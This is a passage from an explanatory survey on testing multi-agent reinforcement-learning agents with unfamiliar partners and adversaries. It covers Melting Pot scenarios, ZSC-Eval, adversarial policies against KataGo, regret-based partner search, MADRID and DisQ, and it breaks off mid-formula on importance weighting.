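Researchers also use the games for other purposes, and good results in those studies don't show how agents would perform with strangers. Toledo and Prorok (2024) say they left the test scenarios out of *CoDreamer* because they wanted to measure cooperation among agents that train together. Their agents learned much faster than a standard method over 500,000 steps, partly by sending each other messages in a code they learned during training. A stranger might not understand this code, so the missing tests would be particularly informative.

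*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five of the games and tests them on a sixth. This measures how well they cope with a new game, so a failure could come from the unfamiliar rules as easily as from the other players. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to check whether an observer can recognise a character's assigned personality from how it moves and acts, but a character could pass that check and still be a poor partner.

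Some other recent papers mention Melting Pot but don't report a return for each test scenario. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) claims the highest average performance over three settings, only one of which is a Melting Pot game. In *Dreaming of Others*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes an agent that learns to predict its teammates separately from the rest of its surroundings. Leroy-Stone plans to use Melting Pot to test how the agent copes with unfamiliar norms and conventions, but reports no experiments.

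## How much human work is saved, and how much more could be?

Melting Pot saves labour mainly because its designers use each game, or "substrate", for several tests. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates in 2021, or about four per substrate. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues had over 250 scenarios from over 50 substrates, or about five per substrate. For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues had 22 public and 51 held-out scenarios in only four substrates, or about 18 per substrate. One substrate can evidently support many more than five scenarios, and the main suite has fewer per substrate because its designers chose to keep adding substrates.

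However, these counts overstate the number of new behaviours. A scenario also specifies how many of the players are bots, so one type of bot in a seven-player game can give six scenarios, with one to six bots. Some of these would be quite different tests, as the conditional cooperators in *Clean Up* show, but the designer only had to think of one behaviour.

### Hours of work

Let $G$ be the hours it takes to build a game and $B$ the hours it takes to add one scenario. With $n$ scenarios per game, each scenario takes $G/n+B$ hours on average. A designer who built a new game for every test would spend at least $G$ hours on each. Compared with that, the share of the labour that remains is at most

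$$\frac{G/n+B}{G}=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{B}{G}.$$

If adding a scenario takes a tenth as long as building a game, the share is 35% with four scenarios per game and about 16% with 18. If adding one takes half as long, the shares are 75% and 56%. Beyond a few scenarios per game, the saving depends mostly on $B/G$.

That ratio is unknown. Leibo and colleagues write that reinforcement learning let them create their scenarios "rapidly", but they don't report in the main text how many hours it took to build the games or make the bots. The argument for a large saving is based on the number of scenarios and on the paper's comparison between a new test environment and a new computer game.

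The comparison fits some of the games better than others. Eight of the 21 games from 2021 have the same token-collecting rules and differ mainly in their payoffs and number of players. *Commons Harvest* has three versions, four other sets of rules have two each, and only *Clean Up* and *Allelopathic Harvest* share their rules with no other game. The 21 games therefore use about eight sets of rules. The first game with a given set of rules may well take as much work as a new computer game, but later versions do not, so part of the saving comes from ordinary reuse of code.

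Reusing a game would save labour even if a programmer wrote all the co-players by hand. Reinforcement learning adds a further saving only if rewarding a behaviour takes less work than programming it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that it does in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperative agents. They rate hand-written partners as taking a lot of work and partners trained on chosen rewards as taking little, but give no hours for either. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. A set of hand-written rules won the Melting Pot contest, so people can program competent players for at least some of these games. Teiletche and colleagues have shown that language models can write partner programs too.

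The training algorithm works out the actions that produce a behaviour, but people still do the rest of the work. They build the game and decide which events its software will report. They think of a behaviour worth testing, choose the rewards, pick the bot's training partners and write the script if the bot is a puppet. They decide how many places bots will fill and judge whether the finished bot behaves as intended. Most of this work recurs with every new behaviour, so it belongs to $B$, and further savings have to come from automating it.

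### Computing

Training the exploiters takes a large part of the computation, at up to a billion steps each. With just one exploiter per scenario, the 85 scenarios from 2021 could require 85 billion steps, and the 250 in the larger suite could require 250 billion. Reusing a game doesn't reduce this training, because every new scenario needs its own exploiter. The bots also need training, although one bot can appear in several scenarios.

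Running a finished test takes far less computing than creating one. In the contest's final round, each entry played 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 episodes in total. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that is about 4 million steps, less than half a percent of one full exploiter run. Most of the computing for a test is therefore done before any agent is tested, and many developers can use the result. Training an agent to enter takes more computing than testing it. The contest's sponsors offered up to $50,000 worth of computing, five times the prize money, to teams that lacked it or came from underrepresented groups.

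### Tests written by hand

People can test agents without training exploiters by stating in advance what a good agent should do. Knott and colleagues did this in Overcooked, borrowing the idea of unit testing, in which programmers check software on particular inputs with known correct outputs. They first listed situations that a cook might face, and turned each one into a starting position where any person could see the right response. They then watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately odd ways, to find situations missing from their list.

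The resulting suite covers ten situations. Five concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Three concern what the partner is doing. For example, if both cooks are holding an onion and the partner is closer to the pot, the agent should put its onion down. The last two require memory, because the partner either stands still or moves at random and the agent has to take over its work. Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation, since small changes in position can alter what a trained agent does. They ran the tests 50 times in four kitchens, and no trained agent scored above 65%.

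These tests can identify a fault more directly than a return can, since an agent that won't put down its onion fails a specific test. They also showed an effect that average reward did not show. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from positions in games between people, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell.

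Hand-written tests are less useful when several responses would be reasonable. If the partner is holding a plate and the pot needs an onion, the agent should fetch an onion. If the partner's hands are empty, fetching either a plate or an onion could be right, depending on what the partner prefers. Knott and colleagues discarded such situations, although these are the ones where two players need a convention. A scenario scored by return can include them, because the score is based on the number of soups, regardless of who fetches what.

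### Letting entrants supply the opponents

In a tournament, the entrants make the co-players, so the organiser doesn't have to. The entrants would have done most of this work anyway. If the organisers of the 2023 contest had matched its 23 finalists in pairs in a two-player game, they would have had 253 pairings without training any bots.

The savings reduce the organiser's control over the comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that the agents in such a comparison may already have met some of their opponents, or very similar ones, in training. If method A trains its agents with a collection of self-play agents and the tournament includes the same collection, A has an unfair advantage over method B. The organiser could remove those opponents for A only, but then A and B would face different tests. Removing them for both may leave the tournament without an important type of opponent.

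Training new opponents with the same method may not make them behave differently. Wang and colleagues trained several populations with one method, varying the random starting point, the settings and the shape of the network, and the populations still learned similar behaviour. Unfamiliar agents can therefore behave much like familiar ones, so a designer who wants different behaviour has to specify it in some way.

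### Drawing behaviours from a list of rewards

ZSC-Eval partly automates that request. The name refers to zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without further training. Its designers choose a list of events and a few possible weights for each, and a computer draws combinations of them. For Overcooked, the choices are:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
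| Taking a plate from the dispenser | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
| Putting an ingredient in the pot | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −20, 0 |
| Standing still | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Weight on the game's own reward | 0.1, 1 |

If $r$ is the game's own reward, $\phi$ the list of events that have just happened and $w$ the list of weights, the partner learns from

$$r_w=r+\phi\cdot w.$$

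At most three events can have a nonzero weight. If this limit doesn't apply to the weight on the game's own reward, the table allows 548 different reward functions, all built from 15 nonzero numbers that people chose.

Suppose the computer draws a partner's rewards as 10 for filling the pot and −20 for delivering a soup, with full weight on the game's own reward. Both cooks normally get 20 points for a delivered soup, so this partner gains nothing by delivering one itself but still gains 20 when the other cook does. It should therefore learn to fill pots and leave the deliveries to the other cook. Wang and colleagues keep the game's own reward in the formula so that partners don't learn to sabotage the kitchen.

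Each partner trains with a second cook that learns only from the game's reward. By the end of training, this second cook should be close to a best response to the partner, so a single run produces both a test partner and an estimate of how well an agent could do with it. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidate partners this way and discarded any that could not deliver a soup even with the cook they had trained with.

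With this shortcut, a partner that learns alongside only one other cook may develop habits that only the two of them share. An unfamiliar agent could then fail because of a habit that isn't captured by any weight in the table. Melting Pot's more varied training partners are meant to reduce this risk.

### Choosing partners that require different responses

Many of the candidate partners are alike, so a test that used all of them would favour agents that suit the most common type. Wang and colleagues keep the partners for which the agent's best responses differ most, rather than those that behave most differently, because two partners can behave very differently and still require the same response.

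In a hypothetical kitchen, an agent could be paired with any of three partners. The first stands still in a corner, the second paces an empty aisle, and the third puts onions in the pot. The agent's best response to either of the first two is to cook alone. With the third, it should leave the onions to its partner and fetch plates.

| Partner | Rests | Lengths of the aisle walked | Onions put in the pot | Best response: onions put in the pot | Best response: plates fetched |
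|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rester | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Pacer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Onion cook | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

ZSC-Eval measures diversity with a determinant. Let $\theta_i$ list how often the best response to partner $i$ causes each event. The method multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the products to get $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, then calculates the determinant of the table of all these values. For two partners, this is

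$$\det K=(\theta_1\cdot\theta_1)(\theta_2\cdot\theta_2)-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

The result is zero if the two lists are the same or one is a multiple of the other.

Suppose the test has room for two partners. If the designer applies the formula to the partners' own behaviour, the rester and the pacer score $100\times100-0=10{,}000$, while either of them paired with the onion cook scores $100\times36-0=3{,}600$. The designer would pick the rester and the pacer, and an agent that always cooks alone would get a perfect score. If the designer applies the formula to the best responses instead, the rester and the pacer score $10\times10-10^2=0$, while either of them paired with the onion cook scores $10\times4-2^2=36$. The designer would include the onion cook, and the same agent would waste time carrying onions the kitchen doesn't need.

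Hundreds of candidates form too many possible sets to compare them all, so the computer draws many sets at random, favoring those with larger determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. To include less skilled cooks, it then adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when they and their best responses earned about half as much. The final test has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen.

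Wang and colleagues compared the two criteria on 176 candidates in a ring-shaped kitchen. Selecting by best response gave more varied best responses, as expected, since the method maximises that variety. It also gave more varied behaviour among the chosen partners, which is more persuasive. In particular, they used the counters more often.

As published, the measure uses raw counts, so doubling every entry for one best response quadruples the determinant, even though the cook is only repeating the same actions more often. The measure also ignores the order of events, so a cook that alternates between onions and plates gets the same counts as one that fetches all the onions first.

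The list of events also limits how many partners can be compared using the determinant, because the determinant is always zero when there are more partners than kinds of event. Three arrows drawn on a flat sheet of paper enclose no volume for the same reason. A designer who wants a larger set would need a longer list of events or another measure. Wang and colleagues found that the determinant rose and then fell as they enlarged the set from 2 to 15 partners, and they suggest that correlated partners were the cause.

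### Scoring against the best response

ZSC-Eval scores an agent by dividing its return with each partner by the return of the best response to that partner. If an agent earns 60 with a clumsy partner and the best response earns 80, the ratio is 0.75. If it also earns 60 with a skilled partner and the best response earns 200, the ratio is 0.3. Both results would count equally in an average of returns. Using this measure, Wang and colleagues found that existing training methods did worse with skilled partners than with moderate ones.

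The method then discards the highest and lowest quarters of the ratios and averages the rest. This keeps a few badly estimated best responses from distorting the score, but it can also hide serious failures. An agent that scores 0.8 with 15 partners and 0 with another five would get the same 0.8 as an agent that scores 0.8 with all 20. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread of the ratios, but the spread of the middle half alone would miss this failure too. A developer who cares how an agent performs with unfamiliar partners would need to see the lowest scores.

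The ratio suits games where all players share the same reward and returns are never negative. It could be meaningless in Coins, where returns can be negative. An agent would also score higher for exploiting a partner that always cooperates.

The method takes much more computation with more players, because it requires a best response to each combination of partners. Two-player kitchen games need only one best response per partner. In a three-player football exercise, six partners made 168 combinations. Melting Pot has games with 16 players, so a designer would have to choose a small sample of the combinations.

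### Do the generated partners predict results with people?

Wang and colleagues checked their method against 145 people, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared the human players' ranking of five training methods with the ranking from each kind of test partner. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test partners | Correlation in Coordination Ring | Correlation in Counter Circuit |
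|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents that imitate recorded human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The agreement is encouraging, but with five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. In one of the two kitchens, ZSC-Eval did no better than agents that imitate people. Self-play also came last in every ranking, which makes the rankings look more alike. The clearest result is that self-play agents made poor test partners in Counter Circuit, where the top method in their ranking was fourth in the human ranking.

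ZSC-Eval may also favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), one of the methods it compares, because HSP trains agents with partners that learn from event rewards, much as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners. HSP came first in 13 of 27 comparisons. This could instead mean that such training prepares agents well for unfamiliar partners, and HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, however, ZSC-Eval ranked it second and people ranked it third. Wang and colleagues criticise tournaments for overlap between training and test partners, but their own test has a milder form of this problem.

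Good partners also cannot make up for a game that requires little cooperation. The methods barely differed in two commonly used kitchens, where even self-play did well. Wang and colleagues got larger differences by designing kitchens where cooks must pass each other ingredients or share a narrow corridor, and by increasing the number of recipes from one to as many as five. This design work is part of $G$, so automating the choice of partners may lead designers to spend more time on the games.

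People still have to specify the events, their possible weights, the limits on combinations and the number of partners. The list of events matters most, because it determines what the partners learn, how the method describes the best responses and which partners it keeps. If nobody lists an event for helping a partner who has fallen behind, no reward will directly encourage such help and the diversity measure won't register it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list needs careful work and is hard to complete. For football, they had to write a new one, with events such as passes and shots. They suggest that language models could design the rewards, but Teiletche and colleagues' results with such rewards give reason for caution.

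### Choosing tests that several agents fail

A generated test may be easy, impossible or relevant to only one agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use a group of trained policies to filter out such tests. Each test is a starting position in a single-player game, along with a fixed sequence of random numbers so that the same policy always gets the same result. If $f$ of the $m$ policies fail, the difficulty is

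$$d=\begin{cases}f/m & \text{if at least one policy passes,}\\0 & \text{if every policy fails.}\end{cases}$$

With 15 policies, a test that 14 of them fail has a difficulty of about 0.93. If all 15 fail, the difficulty drops to zero, because nobody has shown that the test can be passed.

The method also sorts tests into a grid by how differently the policies play from the starting position and how confident they are in their actions. It keeps only the hardest test in each cell. Without the grid, the 2,500 hardest tests in the game Asterix defeated about 95% of a second group of policies. But a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so the tests seem to have been largely alike. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly among the policies.

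In Seaquest, a submarine game, an average of 77% of the 20 policies in the second group failed the tests that Betten and colleagues chose using one policy. When they used 15 policies to choose the tests, the figure rose to 92%. The gain in Space Invaders was only about 6 percentage points, but the filter helped there in another way. When tests were chosen because a single policy failed them, the larger group could confirm that only 49% were possible, or 38% with another method of generating tests. Some of the unconfirmed tests may have been possible for a better player, but a designer could not tell which.

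More policies make the tests harder, with diminishing returns. The highest possible difficulty is 0.5 with two policies, 0.8 with five and 0.95 with 20, while the compute needed to run the tests grows in proportion to the number of policies. Training the policies also takes a lot of compute. Betten and colleagues trained over 100 policies for each of four games, with 200 million steps per policy, or more than 80 billion steps in total, though they needed only some of these policies for the tests. People still had to define failure, choose the two measures for the grid and make sure that the generated positions obeyed the rules. In these experiments, a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps, so the tests reveal little about longer plans.

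Betten and colleagues did not test the method with co-players, but a designer could apply the same filter to scenarios. Running several trained agents in each candidate scenario would show which scenarios were too easy and which no agent could solve. But the filter would also reject some of the most ambitious tests. For example, if every available agent had failed the test of trust in *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, the filter would have given that scenario a difficulty of zero. The designer could avoid this by accepting a specially trained bot's success as proof that a scenario can be solved, even if ordinary agents could not yet learn to solve it.

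### Tools that run the tests

More recent software reduces the work of setting up and running tests. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that attaches to the two functions most game simulators share, one that starts an episode and one that advances it by a step. A tester can insert code before or after either function to change the starting position, disturb an observation or check the result. The tool therefore works with many single-agent and multi-agent games. The user still has to supply the trained policies, the game and the method of testing.

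Gross and colleagues varied a co-player's behaviour without training a new one. They trained two agents to play Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and then forced the first player to open in each of the seven columns. The second player won after four of the openings and lost after the other three. Finding weak replies this way took little effort, but each result also depended on how well the first player continued, so a win for the second player may only show that its opponent played badly.

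Gross and colleagues found faults without an exploiter or a target score. In Cart Pole, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. They looked for cases where the agent succeeded from one starting position but failed from another with the pole closer to upright. They found more than 100, all of them faults because the second position should be easier. A designer could try the same idea with co-players. If a cook does well with a partner that never moves, it should do at least as well with a competent one, and a drop in its return would suggest that the cook gets in its partner's way. A person would still have to decide which partner should be easier to work with.

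Gimitest can also pass a game's source code to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which picks out quantities such as gravity and the length of the pole and writes tests that change them. Gross and colleagues conclude that this works for Cart Pole, where each variation requires changing only one or two numbers. A useful co-player is harder to specify because a person or a model must first think of a behaviour that would expose a weakness. This step is unnecessary if the co-player is rewarded for finding such a behaviour itself.

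## What is learned by training co-players to cause failures?

A person had to think of each behaviour tested so far, or at least write the list of rewards that produced it. A tester who doesn't know an agent's weaknesses can instead use reinforcement learning to find them, by rewarding a co-player whenever the agent does badly. Researchers call such a co-player an adversary. The challengers that Littman trained to beat his soccer policies were early examples. An adversary learns against a fixed agent, unlike an exploiter, which is itself the agent and learns to do well with fixed bots.

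### The tested agent as part of the environment

Fixed bots can count as part of the tested agent's environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, reverse the roles. In a two-player game, the tested policy $\pi$ stays fixed and becomes part of the adversary's environment, which leaves the adversary with an ordinary one-player problem. It looks for the policy $\sigma$ that maximises

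$$J(\sigma)=\mathbb E_{\sigma,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\mathrm{adv}}_t\Big],$$

where $r^{\mathrm{adv}}_t$ is its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains exactly what the tested agent loses, so the adversary that earns the most also does the most harm. Training it takes many games against the tested agent but no access to the inside of the agent's network.

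Let $V(\sigma,\pi)$ be the tested agent's expected return against $\sigma$, and $V_0$ its return against an ordinary opponent. Training produces one particular adversary $\hat\sigma$, which can't do more harm than the worst opponent possible:

$$V_0-V(\hat\sigma,\pi)\;\le\;V_0-\min_\sigma V(\sigma,\pi).$$

The damage a trained adversary causes is a lower bound on the worst case, because the search may have been too short or started in the wrong place. If the adversary wins 86% of its games, the most damaging opponent possible wins at least 86%, but if it wins only 10%, that opponent could win anywhere from 10% to 100%.

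This problem also occurs in practice. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against three agents in a simulated sumo contest. Against two of the agents, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of their games, a lower share than ordinary opponents from the same collection had won. In both cases, training failed to find an opponent as strong as those that already existed.

### Robots that fall over

The searches did much better in other contests. In *You Shall Not Pass*, one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. The adversary had trained for 20 million steps, and the agents in these contests had trained in self-play for at least 680 million.

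The runner failed because it could see the adversary's body, not because it was bad with any opponent that behaves strangely. Gleave and colleagues matched it with one blocker that moved at random and another that didn't move at all, and each blocker won less than 1% of the time. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary. The cause of failure is clearer here than in most of the Melting Pot results.

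Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But a second search produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Training against the adversary alone also made the runner forget how to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent largely prevented this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

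### Repairs that did not last

These robots were not especially capable, so a much stronger agent might not have this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by leading KataGo into a blunder that few people would make, and it loses to human amateurs. More thinking time helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

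People could also understand the strategy that the search found. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without a computer's help. The adversary also won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

KataGo's developer and several researchers have since tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. In each row, the adversary trained against the repaired version or a closely related one.

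| Repair to KataGo | New adversary's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule against ending the game too early | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Practice on positions from the attack, version of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same practice, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same practice, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 |

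The rates are not all comparable, because KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions. Each repair worked well against the adversaries it was designed for. For example, the fixed rule stopped an earlier adversary from winning any of 1,000 games. After the nine rounds of attack and repair, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but the new adversary in the last row beat it with less than 5% of KataGo's computing.

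In those nine rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the versions they were trained to beat. A tester who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the repair had worked. The ninth adversary then beat all the versions, including those three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three versions were no more robust than the last version, and that the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries had got stuck during training.

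Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type and found the same weakness. Having ruled out the type of network, they consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. If they are right, the weakness has the same origin as the private conventions of Hanabi agents, although exposing it in Go took a deliberate search.

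An adversary is therefore a poor permanent test. Once developers have trained against it, a good score shows only that they fixed one version of the problem, so a tester needs to search for new adversaries for each new version of an agent. Two agents then face different opponents, which makes their scores harder to compare than scores against Melting Pot's fixed bots. A tester could give each search the same algorithm, number of attempts and amount of computing, and report these with the result. Even then, one agent might look safer only because the search against it got stuck.

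### Partners who make success impossible

Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. In a kitchen where both cooks share the reward, an adversary that minimises the reward can block the serving counter and make the test impossible for any agent to pass.

A useful search has to look for partners with whom a better agent would have succeeded. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, measure this with cooperative regret. For a tested policy $\pi$ and a partner $\sigma$, it is

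$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\sigma)=V(\sigma,\mathrm{BR}(\sigma))-V(\sigma,\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ is the best response to that partner and $V$ is now the return that the two cooks share. Some invented returns show how this changes the search:

| Partner | Return with its best response | Return with the tested agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the serving counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands in a corner | 100 | 80 | 20 |
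| Only fetches onions | 200 | 90 | 110 |

An adversary that minimises the return would block the counter. If a rule prevented that, it would stand in the corner, because the return there is 80 rather than 90. An adversary that maximises regret would instead act as the onion specialist, the partner with whom the tested agent has the most room to improve.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) prevents sabotage by limiting its search for training partners to those a generative model can produce. Even with this limit, a search that minimised the return found one partner that stood still in a corner and made no attempt to cooperate. Maximising regret instead produced a wider range of partners, and an agent trained with them did better in the one kitchen where the paper compares the two objectives.

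However, regret alone does not rule out sabotage. Suppose a partner cooks normally if the other cook begins by touching the north wall, and otherwise blocks the counter for the rest of the episode. The best response to this partner touches the wall and earns 200. The tested agent has no reason to touch the wall, so it earns nothing, and the regret is 200. That regret is higher than for any partner in the table, even though the test only checks whether the agent knows a secret signal.

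Wang and colleagues deal with this in two steps. First, they add a reward for being a competent partner, so that the search maximises

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,V(\sigma,\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much competence counts, and they prove how much competence it guarantees. Write $B(\sigma)$ for the return with the best response and $A(\sigma)$ for the return with the tested agent. The search then maximises $(1+\lambda)B(\sigma)-A(\sigma)$. For the most competent partner, $B$ has its highest value, $B_{\max}$. The tested agent cannot earn more than $B_{\max}$ with this partner, so the partner's total is at least $\lambda B_{\max}$. The partner that wins the search must do at least as well, which gives

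$$B(\sigma)\ge\frac{\lambda B_{\max}+A_{\min}}{1+\lambda},$$

where $A_{\min}$ is the lowest return the tested agent can get with any partner. If $B_{\max}=200$ and $A_{\min}=0$, setting $\lambda=3$ ensures that every chosen partner can earn at least 150 with its best response.

The partner with the secret signal would still pass, because it scores 200 with its best response. The second step therefore applies the same formula from every state the players reach in training, as well as from the start of the episode. Once the tested agent has failed to touch the wall, no cook can score with this partner. If the state includes the partner's memory of the missed signal, regret and competence from that state are both zero, and the partner gains nothing by continuing its sabotage.

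*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes several recent remedies for sabotage as incomplete and claims to provide a general one. Each of these papers also proposes its own training method. Wang and colleagues train an agent with the partners they generate, then generate new partners for the improved agent. They report that it does significantly better with unseen partners in two games. Tests could use the same partners, but an agent that had trained with them would need to be tested with different ones.

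High regret also doesn't prove that a single agent could do well with every partner. Wang and colleagues give the example of two players who each take one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they take different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. The best response to either partner succeeds every time, but an agent that can't tell the partners apart will fail half the time even if it chooses at random.

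In practice, a tester has to estimate the best response by training another agent. If that agent is weaker than a true best response, the measured regret will be too low. A small regret can therefore mean that the tested agent is good, that the search missed a partner that would expose the tested agent's failures, or that the search found such a partner but the newly trained agent didn't learn to play well with it.

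### Changing the position instead of the player

A tester can also search for failures without training a new policy. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) describe MADRID, a method that changes the positions of the players and the ball in a simulated football match. They applied it to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier methods by a large margin.

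MADRID compares TiZero with a collection of reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. From each starting position $\theta$, a reference policy $\pi_R$ plays against TiZero's policy $\pi_T$, and TiZero also plays against itself. The estimated regret is

$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T),$$

where a goal for the first-named team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0. A positive result means that the reference policy did better than TiZero from the same position and against the same opponent. This is again a lower bound on the true regret, since a perfect team might have done better still.

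The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the position with the highest regret for each combination of area and reference policy. It then moves the players and the ball slightly in one of the stored positions and keeps the new version if its regret is higher. On random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. After the search, a reference policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions and scored against it within 128 steps in about 70% of cases (a full match has 3,000 steps).

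Recordings of these positions show specific faults in TiZero. It often passed to players who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted, so they were bad at stopping an opponent who moved slowly with the ball. A reference policy handled the same positions better, so the recordings usually show what TiZero should have done. By contrast, an adversary in Go shows how to beat an agent, but not necessarily how the agent should have replied.

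However, some of the regret estimates are probably too high. Each one is an average of only four runs, and the method keeps the highest estimates out of many tries. Suppose TiZero never scores against itself from a certain kind of position, while a reference policy scores 30% of the time and never concedes. The true regret is then 0.3. The reference policy would score four times out of four with probability $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. In 1,000 tries at such positions, about eight would show a regret of 1, and the method would keep those. A tester could correct for this by replaying the stored positions several more times and using only the new results.

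MADRID also doesn't show whether a position would ever come up in a match, because it places 20 players and a ball anywhere on the pitch. An adversary has to reach a failure from a normal start by making legal moves, so every failure it finds is at least possible in play.

### Teams that disagree about the future

Adversaries and MADRID both have to play out an episode before they know whether it is a useful test. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict this in advance. Their method, DisQ, works with teams whose agents share a reward and each estimate the return they can expect. Since the reward is the same for all, the estimates should roughly agree. If $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ is agent $i$'s estimate in starting state $s$, the total disagreement is

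$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\big|Q_i^{\max}(s)-Q_j^{\max}(s)\big|.$$

For three agents that expect returns of 100, 90 and 20, the pairwise differences are 10, 80 and 70, so $D=160$. DisQ runs a test only if $D$ is above a threshold, usually chosen so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. It can select from random starting states or from those produced by a genetic search, which combines and slightly alters the states that led to the lowest returns.

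Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its return is among the lowest 5% or so in random testing of the same team. In *Speaker Listener*, one agent knows the destination but can't move, and has to guide another that can. In *Simple Spread*, the agents have to cover several landmarks without colliding. In *Knight Wizard Zombies*, a knight and a wizard fight off zombies. The results differ widely between the three:

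| Method | *Speaker Listener*, separate networks | *Simple Spread*, three agents with a shared network | *Knight Wizard Zombies*, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Random with DisQ | 11.4% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Genetic | 10.8% | 20.7% | 5.7% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 22.7% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

In *Speaker Listener*, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. DisQ made both kinds of search worse in *Simple Spread* with three agents, but it helped in most other versions of that game. In *Knight Wizard Zombies*, starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in returns, so searching over them could find little.

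The method needs access to each agent's estimates, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. It also defines failure relative to the team's usual play, so a very weak team and a very strong one would both fail about 5% of the time in random testing. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low return doesn't show whether the agents failed to coordinate or one of them played badly.

### From failures to a failure rate

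DisQ's 22.7% is the failure rate in episodes it selected as likely to fail, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The same problem arises with adversaries. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no direct part in the tested agents' task but interfere with it through their shared surroundings. In a driving simulator, this reduced the tested agents' success rate by 80% on a highway and by 40% at an intersection. These results show that other road users can cause such failures, but not how often they would in ordinary driving.

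A tester who knows how traffic normally behaves can use importance weighting to estimate how often a car would fail in normal traffic. In a road test, the other vehicles are part of the tested car's environment, and the tester can train or program them to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. The tester then gives each failure less weight, in proportion to how much more often its cause occurred in the test than in normal traffic.

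Let $x$ be everything the surrounding traffic does during a drive, $p(x)$ its natural probability and $f(x)$ the probability that the tested car then crashes. If the test produces $x$ with probability $q(x)$ instead, the natural crash rate is

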